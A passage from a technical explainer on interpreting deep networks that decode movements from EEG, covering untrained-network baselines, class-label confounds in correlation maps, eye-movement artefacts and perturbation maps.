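$$D_{e,b} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{f=1}^{K} \left|r^{\text{trained}}_{f,e,b}\right| - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{f=1}^{K} \left|r^{\text{untrained}}_{f,e,b}\right|$$

If three trained filters have correlations of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1, and three untrained ones have 0.2, −0.2 and 0.2, the average absolute correlations are 0.3 and 0.2, and the difference $D$ is 0.1.

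A positive $D$ means that, on average, the trained filters follow band power more closely than random ones. In an example map for the alpha band, Schirrmeister and colleagues show positive differences concentrated over the hand areas of the left and right sensorimotor cortex. This location is further evidence of learning, since random weights would not be expected to favour those electrodes over others with equally strong alpha.

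A positive difference between the trained and untrained networks' correlations is evidence that training made band power easier to read out linearly, which is useful to the next layer. Such systematic differences have also been interpreted as a sign that training created representations with more information about band power, which is slightly too strong. An untrained layer can already hold alpha power that no single filter shows, for example in two filters a quarter of a cycle apart, and training may only have made it visible in individual filters.

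The average correlation can be the same in the trained and untrained networks even when individual filters differ greatly. For example, four untrained filters with correlations of 0.15 each have the same average as four trained filters with correlations of 0.6, 0, 0 and 0. Here, training has produced one specialised filter and removed the other three filters' correlation with the feature. Plotting the distribution of correlations across filters, or at least reporting the largest correlation, reveals the change.

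A negative difference $D$ means that the average filter follows band power less closely after training than before. Training may have suppressed a rhythm that random filters pass on, or shifted the filters toward other features that predict the class better. $D$ can also be negative when a few filters follow band power closely and the rest respond to something else, so a negative value doesn't show that the network no longer represents band power.

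Equal differences in correlation can also mean very different gains in shared variance. If the average correlation rises from 0.05 to 0.15, the variance a typical filter shares with band power rises from 0.25% to 2.25%. If it rises from 0.85 to 0.95, the shared variance rises from 72% to 90%. Publishing the trained and untrained maps next to their difference lets readers distinguish these cases.

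### Tuned units in random networks

Random networks can contain units that appear to respond to something much more specific than a rhythm. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2021) reported in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* that some units in an untrained network responded most strongly to images with a particular number of items. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, Nasr and Nieder (2021) repeated the test on their own network before and after it learned to classify photographs of objects.

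The experiment used 600 images with zero to four dots. One set of images kept dot size constant, another kept total dot area and brightness constant, and a third varied the dots' shapes. A unit counted as number-selective if its output depended on the number of dots but not on the set. Of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer, 10.47% passed this test after training, compared with an average of 16.91% before training across 100 random initialisations.

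By this count, training removed number selectivity, but the selectivity before training was of lower quality. Responses of the untrained units varied much more (average standard error 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.043 after training), and their preferred numbers clustered at the ends of the range. A unit that prefers zero or four dots may simply respond less, or more, with every added dot. About a third of the untrained number-selective units preferred zero. An empty image cannot match the others in dot area or brightness, so some of these units could be responding to darkness.

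Baek, Song and colleagues looked for face-selective units in the image-recognition network AlexNet after giving it random weights (*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, 2021). They compared the units' responses to faces with their responses to hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer responded significantly more to faces.

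The study used a significance threshold of 0.001 without correcting for the number of units, so some false positives are certain. If no unit distinguished faces from other images, at most 0.05% of the units, or about 22, should pass the threshold with a stronger response to faces. The first two layers stayed below that level, with 0.008% and 0.047%. The last layer reached 0.58%, more than ten times that level, so chance does not explain the result.

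Further tests support this. The units also preferred faces in four sets of images that had not been used to select them, and they responded less when Baek and colleagues scrambled the parts of the faces. A classifier trained on the outputs of 465 face-selective units from one network detected faces about as well as one trained on all 43,264 units. But the classifier had to learn the task from examples, and the random network only supplied outputs that differed between faces and other images.

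Baek and colleagues tested 1,000 other categories of objects and found selective units for only 39. These tended to be categories whose images produced responses that clustered together in the last layer (the correlation between this clustering and the number of selective units was 0.59). A plausible reason for selectivity in an untrained network is that random filters respond similarly to similar images, so some of its more than 40,000 units will happen to separate a category whose members look alike.

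Training on images that included faces then reduced the number of face-selective units (the comparison covers 4,267 units before training and 3,585 after), but the remaining ones were more selective, and the classifier detected faces better. Baek and colleagues suggest that training sharpens strongly tuned units and prunes weakly tuned ones. Subtracting the untrained count from the trained count would therefore give a negative number for a feature that the network had come to represent better.

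It is better to compare the whole distributions of correlations in the trained and untrained networks. Finding a unit in a trained network that follows alpha power is weak evidence of learning, because a search through thousands of random units would probably find one too. An average over all filters is less affected by this problem, but it can miss the sharpening that Baek and colleagues found.

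### When the input already contains the feature

How much a trained network differs from an untrained one also depends on the input. Ahmed, Downer and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex*, played English sentences and monkey calls to squirrel monkeys and fed the same sounds to six speech-recognition networks. They then used linear regression to predict the firing of the monkeys' auditory neurons, in 50-millisecond steps, from the outputs of each network layer. As a baseline, they reset the networks' weights to random initial values and fitted the regressions again.

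Two of the networks take in the raw sound wave. The other four take in a spectrogram, which gives the sound's strength in each frequency band at each moment and is the acoustic counterpart of band power. The trained networks predicted the neurons' activity better than the untrained ones at almost every layer, but the gap was much smaller in the networks with spectrogram input. Ahmed and colleagues' explanation is that a network with raw input has to learn something like a spectrogram, whereas the others already receive one and pass its information on even with random weights.

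The 2017 networks take raw voltages as input, so the trained and untrained maps can differ substantially. If an EEG network took band power as input, the untrained map would already show high correlations, and a small difference between the maps would be little evidence of whether the trained network relied on band power.

Ahmed and colleagues also argue that untrained networks are mostly linear, because small initial weights keep the outputs near zero, where many nonlinear functions are close to a straight line. A linear network cannot compute power, so this seems to contradict the idea that random filters detect power. The argument depends on the architecture, however. It holds for ELU, whose output barely reflects power at small amplitudes, but not for ReLU, which bends at zero, or for max-pooling. The deep network from 2017 uses max-pooling in every block, so its untrained version should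 detect power to some degree even with small weights.

This may also explain why Baek and colleagues found about the same number of face-selective units when they varied the spread of the random weights from 5% to 200% of the usual value. AlexNet uses ReLU, so if the biases (constants added to each filter's outputs) are zero, doubling all the weights of a layer doubles its outputs and leaves their order unchanged.

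### Which untrained network?

There are several ways to make a network "untrained", and each keeps different properties of the trained one.

| Baseline | What it shares with the trained network | What a difference can reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Saved initial weights | Architecture and starting point | Everything that changed during training |
| Fresh initialisation | Architecture | Training, plus the luck of two random draws |
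| Random weights matched in scale | Architecture, mean and variance of the weights in each layer | How training arranged and distributed the weights |
| Permuted trained weights | Architecture and the exact set of weights in each layer | How training arranged the weights |
| Training on shuffled labels | Architecture, recordings and training procedure | The link between recordings and labels |

Using the saved initial weights rather than a fresh initialisation lets the analyst compare the correlations filter by filter, because each trained filter developed from the initial filter with the same index. The analyst can then see whether a few changed a lot or many changed a little.

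Matching the scale of the weights and permuting them can produce quite different networks. If a layer has the weights 0, 0, 0 and 4, any permutation keeps the one large weight, while random numbers from a normal distribution with the same mean (1) and variance (3) would typically give several weights of moderate size. Permuting within a filter also preserves the sum of its weights, so a filter that does not respond to constant voltages still won't, but its frequency tuning can change. At 250 samples per second, the weights 1, 1, −1, −1 respond most strongly near 50 Hz, while 1, −1, 1, −1 respond most strongly at 125 Hz.

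Ahmed and colleagues found that one network predicted responses to monkey calls much worse with its trained weights permuted than with freshly initialised weights. They attribute this to the size of trained weights, which can push outputs into the flat parts of the nonlinear functions, where information is lost. A baseline with permuted weights would then be too low and would exaggerate the effect of training.

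Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found the opposite effect of scale in language models. They analysed the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break down a layer's outputs into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge where in a text the feature was active. Features scored higher when these judgements were more accurate.

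Heap and colleagues compared each trained model with its own initial weights and with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained model. A control in which every word got a new random input vector each time it appeared scored close to chance, so the scoring method doesn't give every model a high score. On several measures, the random models with matched mean and variance were more similar to the trained model than the initial model was. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because the sizes of the weights can change greatly during training.

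If the baseline uses the initial weights, part of the difference between the trained and untrained networks might therefore come only from the trained network's larger weights. The same could happen in an EEG network that uses ELU with average pooling. Larger random weights push the signals into the curved part of ELU, which strengthens the untrained network's correlations with band power and reduces the difference between the two networks.

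Heap and colleagues also measured whether each feature responded to one particular word fragment or to many different ones. Features became less tied to single fragments in the deeper layers of the trained models, but not in those of the random models. The description scores had not shown this effect of training.

### Randomising layers and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made such comparisons a standard check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered for a network's decision. They replaced the trained weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and separately trained networks on shuffled labels. Some methods produced nearly the same maps despite these changes, so those maps could hardly reflect what the network had learned.

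Two later papers questioned how much the check proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the trained and random networks' maps may look alike because of the task. If the relevant object is also the most conspicuous thing in the image, both maps can highlight it, but for different reasons. Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, pointed out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. Channels with large outputs will probably still contribute strongly, so even a good method should produce somewhat similar maps before and after randomisation.

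The first objection also applies to correlation maps. If the electrodes with the strongest alpha are also the ones that distinguish the movements, both random and trained filters will correlate with them, so similar maps from the two networks would not mean that the method cannot detect learning.

In response to the second objection, an analyst can test what block 3 adds by keeping the trained weights of blocks 1 and 2 and randomising only block 3. If the map for block 3 hardly changes, the block mostly passes on what the earlier ones extracted. A fully random network cannot separate block 3's contribution from that of the earlier blocks, because those are randomised too.

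Comparing the trained network with one trained on shuffled labels tests how much the correct labels contributed to the correlation map. A comparison with an untrained network can't isolate this, because training makes the weights grow and adapts the filters to the recordings even when the labels are arbitrary. If the map from the network trained on shuffled labels looks like the map from the properly trained network, the correct labels contributed little.

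For EEG, the shuffling has to move labels between whole trials, so that all crops of a trial keep the same label. Schirrmeister and colleagues used early stopping, which ends training based on performance on held-out data. With shuffled labels, that performance never rises above chance for long, so early stopping might end training almost at once and return a nearly untrained network. Fixing the number of training steps in advance makes the comparison fairer. Even then, the network may favour features that help it memorise individual trials, such as a slow drift in alpha power over the session, so this baseline is not neutral either.

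A freshly initialised network is the sensible default baseline because it shows what the architecture does without any training. A second baseline, with random weights scaled to match the trained network's, takes little extra compute because it needs no training either. If the trained network differs much less from this second baseline than from the first, part of the original difference is due to the size of the weights.

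### Normalisation and random seeds

The deep network uses batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each convolution to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before they reach ELU. During training, batch normalisation computes the mean and variance from the current batch and keeps running averages of both. After training, it uses the stored averages.

Batch normalisation in an untrained network has not yet stored a mean and variance from data, so PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks, starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the analyst switches the untrained network to evaluation mode, batch normalisation leaves its outputs practically unchanged, whereas it rescales those of the trained network. The two maps then differ partly because only one network has working normalisation. If outputs are far from the usual scale, the ELU activation function may also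 be almost linear in one network but not in the other.

The remedy is to run recordings through the untrained network in training mode without updating its weights. With PyTorch's default setting, each batch contributes 10% to the running averages, so after 50 batches the starting values account for only about 0.5%. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen inputs to zero during training, has to stay off because it would add noise to the stored values. In the deep network, it drops half of the inputs to every convolutional layer after the first.

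An untrained network's weights are also a single random draw. Baek and colleagues report an average of 250 face-selective units across 100 random networks, with a standard deviation of 63. A study with one random network could easily have found 190 or 310. The standard error of the average would be about 20 with ten networks and is about 6 with 100.

Averaging over filters removes some of this randomness from a correlation map, but not all. The 200 filters in block 4 all receive their input through the same random filters in blocks 1 to 3, so an unusual draw in block 1 affects them all. Schirrmeister and colleagues mention only "an untrained model" and don't say how many they used. The group average smooths out much of the variation if each of the 14 subjects had a different random network, but if they all shared one seed (the number that determines the random draw), the peculiarities of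 that draw could remain in the average.

With several untrained networks, the analyst can also run a simple test. If the trained network's correlation is higher than that of each of 19 untrained networks, the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. With 99 untrained networks, the p-value can be as low as 0.01. The null hypothesis treats the trained network as one more draw from the distribution of untrained networks, so a low p-value supports a claim about that particular network. For a claim about the training procedure, the analyst also needs several trained networks.

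Hashemnia, Grasse and colleagues (2021) compared a trained network with 100 untrained ones in *Human EEG and Recurrent Neural Networks Exhibit Common Temporal Dynamics*, a study of speech recognition. They correlated each layer's outputs with changes in the loudness of 25 speech recordings. The trained network's recurrent layer, which keeps a memory of earlier input, followed these changes about 140 milliseconds later, as did the listeners' EEG. The untrained recurrent layers did not. All other untrained layers showed some correlation on average, with large variation, and Hashemnia and colleagues concluded that random layers can simply pass on fluctuations in the input.

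The result for the recurrent layer may partly reflect the fact that the correlations were averaged over the 100 networks with their signs kept. The other hidden layers use a form of ReLU, so their outputs are never negative and tend to grow with the input. A recurrent layer can output positive or negative values, and with random weights both are equally likely. Strong correlations in individual networks could therefore have cancelled out in the average. Averaging absolute values, as in the 2017 maps, avoids this.

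### Features that were present before training

A trained network can depend on a feature that it did not learn during training. In *xEEGNet*, Zanola, Tshimanga and colleagues (2025) trained the shallow network from the 2017 study to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease, people with frontotemporal dementia and healthy people by their EEG. The first layer's weights barely changed during training, and the trained filters passed almost the same frequencies as the initial random filters.

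They inferred that the first layer probably contributes little to solving the task. Alternatively, the 40 random filters may already pass enough of every band for the later layers to use. The learning rate was also low (0.00005), so other settings might have changed the filters more.

Subtracting the untrained network's map from the trained network's map would be misleading here. If the baseline used the saved initial weights, the first layer would show almost no difference, even if the network's decisions depended entirely on the rhythms that the first-layer filters pass. A freshly initialised baseline would show only the difference between two random draws of the weights.

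The same problem arises when designers build the feature into the network. Zanola and colleagues later developed xEEGNet, a version of the shallow network with 168 parameters, about 200 times fewer than the original. It separates the EEG into specific frequency bands. If designers fix the filters for these bands in advance, the design itself produces high correlations with band power, and an untrained copy will show much of them too. For both networks, one would need a perturbation map to find out whether the decisions depend on band power.

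Subtraction can also produce a difference when neither network's outputs are related to band power. Training can change how quickly a network's outputs vary, which changes the effective sample size and therefore the absolute correlation expected by chance. Suppose that a recording has 10,000 samples and that successive values of band power have a correlation of 0.99. If successive outputs of the untrained network have a correlation of 0.5, the expected absolute correlation with band power is 0.014 by chance. If training raises the correlation between successive outputs to 0.95, the chance level rises to 0.046, and the map has an expected positive difference of about 0.03 at every electrode.

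The training procedure of the 2017 study favours outputs that change slowly, especially in the last layers, because all crops of a trial have the same label and an additional penalty discourages the network from making different predictions for neighbouring crops. To correct for this, the analyst can shuffle the trials separately for the trained and the untrained network, and remove each network's chance level before subtracting one map from the other.

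## Correlating units with class labels, and reading the deeper layers

Training a network to tell classes apart makes the outputs of its later layers correlate with the class. Band power also correlates with the class, since alpha power falls over the hand areas when a hand moves. A unit and a feature can therefore correlate even if the unit never used the feature. Schirrmeister and colleagues raised this concern and supplemented their correlation maps with two other correlations, one between band power and the class labels and one between unit outputs and the class labels.

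### Band power and the class labels

For each class, the analyst builds a series that is 1 during trials of that class and 0 during all other trials. Correlating this series with band power gives one value per class, electrode and band. The 2017 study averaged band power over the last layer's receptive field, which is about two seconds long.

For a 0/1 series, Pearson's coefficient simplifies to

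$$r = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the mean power inside and outside the class, $s$ is the standard deviation of power over all trials, and $p$ is the share of trials in the class. With four equally common classes, the square root is 0.43. If alpha power in right-hand trials lies one standard deviation below its mean in the other trials, $r$ is −0.43.

The group maps for the High-Gamma Dataset showed the pattern known from movement research. Alpha power fell over the left and right sensorimotor areas in hand trials, more strongly on the side opposite the moving hand. In foot trials it fell around the top of the head, above the brain's foot area. Gamma power rose in similar places.

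The four class correlations at an electrode depend on one another because the four 0/1 series always add up to 1. When the classes are equally common, the correlations add up to zero. If alpha then has correlations of −0.4 with the right hand, −0.1 with the left hand and 0 with the feet, its correlation with rest must be 0.5.

The descriptions of this computation conflict on whether correlations from an untrained network's predictions were subtracted. The methods text of the 2017 paper mentions the subtraction, but the caption of the maps calls them independent of the network. In the supplement to their 2018 version, Schirrmeister and colleagues write that they subtracted nothing from the maps for the individual classes, but they still mention the subtraction for the maps that they compared with the network's layers. There is no reason to subtract anything, because neither band power nor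 the labels depend on a network, and subtracting would make the maps depend on one random draw of weights.

### Unit outputs and the class labels

The second computation replaces band power with the outputs of each filter. This gives each filter one correlation for each of the four classes. The 2017 study summarised these correlations in two ways for each layer. The first summary is the mean absolute correlation over all classes and filters. The second takes the largest absolute correlation among the filters for each class and averages these four maxima. The study also computed both summaries for an untrained network and took the difference.

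The two summaries have different upper limits. A filter that outputs 1 in right-hand trials and 0 otherwise has a correlation of 1 with the right-hand series and −1/3 with each of the other three, so its mean absolute correlation is 0.5. The highest possible mean is 0.58, reached by a filter that perfectly separates two classes from the other two. A layer of perfect class detectors would score 0.5 on the first summary and 1 on the second.

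The second summary also depends on the number of filters, because the largest of many chance correlations is larger than the largest of a few. With 160 independent values and unrelated filters, chance alone would give a maximum of about 0.18 for the 25 filters of block 1 and 0.23 for the 200 filters of block 4. Comparing each layer with the same layer of an untrained network largely removes this difference.

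### The results from layer to layer

The 2017 study found that the differences between the trained and untrained correlation maps grew with depth across the four blocks of the deep network, and that the scalp patterns of these differences came to look very similar to those of the power-class maps. In the deeper blocks, unit outputs correlated most with band power at the electrodes where band power distinguished the movements.

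The units' correlations with the class labels also increased with depth. Both summaries rose almost linearly, so no single layer turned the signal into a class decision. Schirrmeister and colleagues wrote that the maps show how learning progresses through the layers. They took these maps, together with their perturbation maps, as evidence that the network had learned to extract and use band power.

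The correlation maps alone don't show that each block extracts band power better than the one before, because the same two trends would appear in a network that classified the movements accurately by some other means.

### Correlation produced by the class label

Take two classes, such as right hand and rest. Suppose that a unit's output $h$ has a correlation of 0.8 with the class $c$ and that alpha power $F$ has a correlation of 0.5 with it. Suppose also that output and power are unrelated among trials of the same class. They still correlate over all trials, because both differ between the classes:

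$$r_{hF} = r_{hc}\,r_{Fc} = 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

The unit might have gotten its class information entirely from gamma power or from a brief voltage deflection after the arrow appeared. The alpha map would show 0.4 in either case.

With four equally common classes, the corresponding formula is

$$r_{hF} = \frac{3}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} r_{hk}\,r_{Fk}$$

where $r_{hk}$ and $r_{Fk}$ are the correlations of the unit and the feature with class $k$. The two companion computations supply all of these numbers. An analyst can therefore calculate the map that the class labels alone would produce and compare it with the real one.

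A perfect right-hand detector has an output identical to the right-hand series, so its correlation with band power at every electrode equals the right-hand power-class correlation. If a noisier detector has a class correlation of 0.8 and its errors are uncorrelated with band power, every correlation shrinks to 80% of its value and the scalp pattern stays the same. Raising the class correlation from 0.2 to 0.8 would make this part of the map four times as strong. The correlation maps of any accurate classifier should therefore become more like the power-class map in the last layers, whichever features it uses.

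Longer averaging windows add to the effect because they smooth out random fluctuations in band power but keep the average difference between the classes. If successive samples of power were independent, a feature with a class correlation of 0.1 in block 1's window of 12 samples would reach 0.52 in block 4's window of 441. Real band power changes more slowly, so the increase would be smaller. Still, both factors in the product tend to grow with depth, and only one of them depends on the network. Subtracting an untrained network's map does not remove the effect, because untrained units have much lower class correlations.

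The 2017 class-correlation analysis only partly addresses the worry. The units' class correlations rose along with their correlations with band power, so the labels could account for some or all of the growth in the maps. If the class correlations had stayed near zero, the labels could not have been responsible. Finding out how much of the growth the labels could account for requires comparing the observed correlations with the products.

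This problem affects the early blocks less. If a unit in block 1 has a class correlation of 0.1 and a feature has a class correlation of 0.5, the label alone would produce a correlation of only 0.05 between them. A correlation of 0.3 would need another explanation.

### Correlating within each class

The remedy is to compare trials of the same class. The analyst subtracts each class's mean from the outputs and from band power, then correlates what remains. For two classes, this is equivalent to the partial correlation, which removes the linear influence of a third variable:

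$$r_{hF\cdot c} = \frac{r_{hF} - r_{hc}\,r_{Fc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{hc}^2)(1-r_{Fc}^2)}} = \frac{0.4 - 0.8 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.75}} = 0$$

If the observed correlation were 0.6, the partial correlation would be 0.2/0.52, or 0.38. The unit would then follow alpha power more closely than the label can explain.

The analyst should subtract the class average at each moment of the trial rather than a single mean per class. Subtracting a constant leaves in place any time course that the trials of a class share.

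One could also compute a separate correlation for each class, which would reveal a unit that follows alpha power during hand movements but not during rest. However, each subject has only about 40 test trials per class. With one independent value per trial, the absolute correlation expected by chance is 0.13, compared with 0.06 for all 160 trials. Subtracting the class averages and then pooling the trials keeps nearly the whole sample.

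Both versions remove real evidence as well as the artefact. For example, a unit that depends only on alpha power might output 1 when power is below 5 and 0 otherwise. If power is 1, 2 and 3 in three right-hand trials and 7, 8 and 9 in three rest trials, its overall correlation with the unit's output is −0.96. But the output is constant within each class, so the within-class correlation is undefined. Deep units can come close to this because ELU gives nearly the same output for all large negative inputs. A within-class correlation near zero therefore does not prove that a unit ignores the feature.

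If a unit outputs band power plus random noise, its correlation with power is lower within classes than overall, and the drop is larger when power differs more strongly between classes. An overall correlation of 0.8 drops only to 0.76 within classes if power correlates with the class label at 0.5. If power correlates with the label at 0.9, it varies little within each class, and the unit's correlation with power drops to 0.5.

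Within a class, a unit and a feature can also correlate because of some other common cause. Subjects in the High-Gamma Dataset moved at their own pace, so faster tapping in some right-hand trials might change alpha, beta and gamma power together. A unit that responds only to gamma would then correlate with alpha even among right-hand trials. The analyst can also control for gamma power in the partial correlation, but only if they thought to measure it.

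It is best to publish the within-class map next to the original map and the map predicted from the labels. If the original and predicted maps agree and the within-class map is blank, the original map offers no evidence about band power beyond the fact that the network classifies well.

### Deeper layers without class labels

Another way to avoid the influence of the class label is to change the input artificially. *Hierarchical internal representation of spectral features in deep convolutional networks* (2017) did this to compare how units respond to the amplitude and the phase of a rhythm. Because the changes are unrelated to the movement class, the label cannot produce a correlation between them and the changes in unit outputs.

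*Decoding Movement-Related Brain Activity*, a chapter of Schirrmeister's later thesis, gives the results by layer. Sensitivity to phase was greatest in the first layer and fell with depth, while sensitivity to amplitude rose. For each band there was one layer in which phase sensitivity vanished and amplitude sensitivity levelled off:

| Band | Layer | Values per second after the earlier pooling steps | Highest frequency these can represent |
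|---|---|---|---|
| High gamma (50–100 Hz) | 2 | 83 | 41.5 Hz |
| Beta (13–30 Hz) | 3 | 28 | 14 Hz |
| Alpha (7–13 Hz) | 4 | 9 | 4.5 Hz |

The last column suggests that this happens because pooling lowers the sampling rate, and a series can represent oscillations only up to half that rate. By layer 2, high-gamma waves are too fast for a single filter to reproduce, although it can still follow their strength. According to the thesis, a network could in principle preserve the phase by spreading it over several filters. In four subjects, phase sensitivity for alpha had already vanished in layer 3.

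These results support the claim that deeper layers become more sensitive to amplitude. They are weaker evidence that training caused the order of the bands, because an untrained network has the same pooling steps. Sensitivity to gamma amplitude levels off in layer 2, so if the gamma correlation map keeps growing in blocks 3 and 4, the class label is a likely cause.

The same project looked for the inputs that drive each filter. For every filter, the researchers took the highest 10% of its outputs over the training trials, using at most one output per trial, and computed the median of the EEG in the corresponding receptive fields. In examples from the first three layers, many medians resembled sine waves. Some in layer 4 were flat at first and then oscillated with growing amplitude.

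Such pictures can reveal shapes nobody thought to test, but in deep layers the class label affects them as well. The highest outputs of a right-hand detector come mostly from right-hand trials, so the median will show features typical of those trials even if the filter does not use them. A median also hides rhythms whose phase varies between windows, because peaks in some windows cancel troughs in others.

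### Eye movements that follow the class

Band power can also correlate with signals that do not come from the brain, because both vary with the class label. The arrows in the High-Gamma Dataset pointed left or right for the hands, down for the toes and up for rest, so the direction of a glance towards the arrow's tip would reveal which of the four classes was shown.

The eye is electrically polarised from front to back, so turning it shifts the voltage at the scalp. According to *Combining EEG and eye tracking*, this shift depends on the direction of the movement and is roughly proportional to its size. Blinks produce a different artefact, and the eye muscles add a brief spike at the start of a movement. The spike hardly depends on the size of the movement, so it can contaminate recordings even when the eyes appear still.

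If a network decoded only these eye signals, its units would still correlate with alpha power over the hand areas, because both vary with the class label, and the map would look physiologically plausible. Schirrmeister and colleagues cite the plausible patterns in their two kinds of map as a sign that the networks relied mainly on brain signals. The correlation maps support this conclusion only if the effect of the label has been removed.

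A band-power map may also fail to show eye movements, because equal shifts to the left and right produce opposite voltages but the same power. Correlating the unit outputs with the raw voltage at electrodes near the eyes is a more direct check.

To limit eye movements, the 2017 study had subjects fixate a mark at the centre of the screen, keep still, and blink and swallow only between trials. The motor-cortex electrodes used for decoding are also farther from the eyes, but the perturbation maps lack this protection because they need a network that takes input from all the electrodes. Automatic cleaning removed only trials in which a voltage exceeded 800 microvolts in either direction.

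They also repeated the decoding after removing frequencies below 4 Hz, where eye movements have most of their power. On the High-Gamma Dataset, the deep network's accuracy fell only from 92.5% to 91.4%, so the network did not need the slow signals to classify well. But they trained a new network on the filtered recordings, so the result does not show that the original network did not use the slow signals.

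The errors are some further evidence that the deep network did not rely heavily on gaze. It confused the left and right hands in 70 of its 170 errors, more than any other pair of classes. Left and right arrows would draw the eyes in opposite directions, which should be easy to distinguish in the EEG, so a network that relied heavily on gaze would probably confuse the two hands less often.

A 4 Hz filter removes only part of the eye signals. *Optimizing EEG Signal Integrity* gives their bandwidth as 3–15 Hz, which includes the whole alpha band. In *Human-AI Teaming Using Large Language Models* (2025), Kapitonova and Ball (the 2017 study's senior author) examined that study's imagined-movement dataset, which used arrows as cues. They averaged the signals from electrodes near the eyes separately for each class and found differences that suggested a blink and a quick glance towards the arrow's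 tip. The fast part of this signal remained after the 4 Hz filter. The High-Gamma Dataset used similar arrows, but its subjects may have fixated better.

*Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) re-examined a study in which people wrote letters in boxes at different positions. A single EEG component that reflected horizontal eye movement was enough to decode the letters with 85.6% accuracy. The researchers then trained a decoder on the L from the first word and all the other letters, and tested it on the L from the second word, which was written with the same hand movement but in a different position. Accuracy did not exceed chance.

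Researchers have to establish how much this matters for each experiment. Bibián and colleagues (2021) showed that eye and head movements can inflate decoding accuracy in a reaching task, and suggested that several earlier motor-decoding studies might have the same problem. In *Comment on "On the Extraction of Purely Motor EEG Neural Correlates"* (2022), Ofner, Pereira and colleagues agreed with the general warning but doubted that the evidence supported it for their own study.

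*Eccentricity Confound in EEG-based Visual Attention Decoding from Gaze-Fixated Neural Tracking* (2026) lists three ways to control for eye movements after the recording: regressing the eye signals out of the EEG, using only electrodes that they affect less, and discarding stretches with rapid eye movements. None of these fully rules out a contribution from the eyes when people can look around freely. The study therefore required strict fixation and still decoded which moving object people were attending to. Its subjects were different from those in the earlier free-viewing experiments, so the comparison cannot show how much the eyes contributed to the earlier results.

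For a movement decoder, the cleanest solution is to design the experiment so that gaze does not depend on class. The cue could be a colour or a tone instead of an arrow, or the arrows could change meaning between runs. If a network trained on one set of cues still decodes the movements under another, it cannot be relying on glances towards the arrows.

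## Changing the input to test whether the network uses a feature

Correlations in the recordings cannot show whether a network would change its predictions if only alpha power were different. To test this, Schirrmeister and colleagues added random noise to the strength of every rhythm and correlated the noise with the resulting changes in the network's outputs. These correlations form the perturbation map. Because the noise is random, it is unrelated to the class, to eye movements and to every other rhythm. If it correlates with the change in an output more strongly than chance would explain, the network must have responded to it.

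### Computing a perturbation map

The 2017 procedure has seven steps:

1. Apply a Fourier transform to each training trial. It splits the signal at each electrode into sine waves of different frequencies, each with an amplitude $A$ and a phase $\theta$.
2. Add noise $\varepsilon$ to every amplitude, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Leave the phases as they are.
3. Turn the altered waves back into a voltage signal with the inverse transform.
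4. Run the network on the original and the altered trial, and subtract one set of outputs from the other. Use the outputs just before the softmax, the final function that turns them into class probabilities.
5. Repeat this with new noise, 400 times in all.
6. For each class, electrode and frequency, correlate the noise with the change in that class's output.
7. Average the correlations over the frequencies in a band and over subjects, and draw a scalp map for each band and class.

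A positive value means that a stronger rhythm at that electrode raises the output for the class. Averaging over subjects can preserve the signs because the right-hand output, unlike a hidden filter, has the same meaning in every subject's network.

The softmax would hide part of the effect. If all four outputs are 0, raising the first by 1 increases its probability by 0.23. If they are 5, 0, 0 and 0, the same change increases it by only 0.01, because the probability is already 0.98.

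Step 2 changes all electrodes and frequencies at once, but their effects can still be separated because the noise values are independent. Suppose that the change in an output is $\Delta y = \sum_j g_j \varepsilon_j$, where $g_j$ is the change per unit of amplitude $j$. The correlation for that amplitude is then

$$r_j = \frac{g_j}{\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}}$$

A trial of 1,125 samples has 563 frequencies, so 128 electrodes give about 72,000 amplitudes. If a network responded equally to all of them, each correlation would be 0.004. With 880 trials and one round of noise, chance would produce an average absolute correlation of 0.027. With 400 rounds and fresh noise for every trial, the chance level drops to 0.0013, and an effect of 0.004 can be detected. Values in a perturbation map are not comparable with those in a correlation map, because each $r_j$ in the formula shrinks as the analyst perturbs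 more inputs, even if the network's response to amplitude $j$ stays the same.

Neural networks can misclassify an input after changes too small for a person to notice. To check for this, Schirrmeister and colleagues measured accuracy on the altered training trials. It stayed above 99.5% of its original value for all perturbations and all subjects. The noise was probably small. With the usual scaling of the Fourier transform, a signal of 1,125 samples with a variance of 1 has a typical amplitude of about 34 at each frequency, so the noise would change it by about 3%. Because the noise hardly ever changed a decision, the map shows which amplitudes push the outputs up or down, but not which ones the network needs to classify correctly.

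Keeping the phases fixed can make a response to voltage look like a response to band power. Suppose a network outputs the voltage 200 milliseconds after the arrow appears. A wave with amplitude $A$ and phase $\theta$ at that moment contributes $A\cos\theta$, so each unit of added amplitude changes the output by $\cos\theta$. If the phase varies randomly between trials, these changes average out to zero. But if the arrow triggers the same deflection in every trial, the phase is always the same, so the changes add up and the map shows an effect of amplitude even though the network doesn't compute band power.

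### The maps for movement decoding

On average across electrodes, the output for rest rose with alpha and beta amplitude and fell with gamma amplitude. The outputs for the three movements fell as amplitudes between 20 and 30 Hz rose. Both results fit the known effects of movement on these bands.

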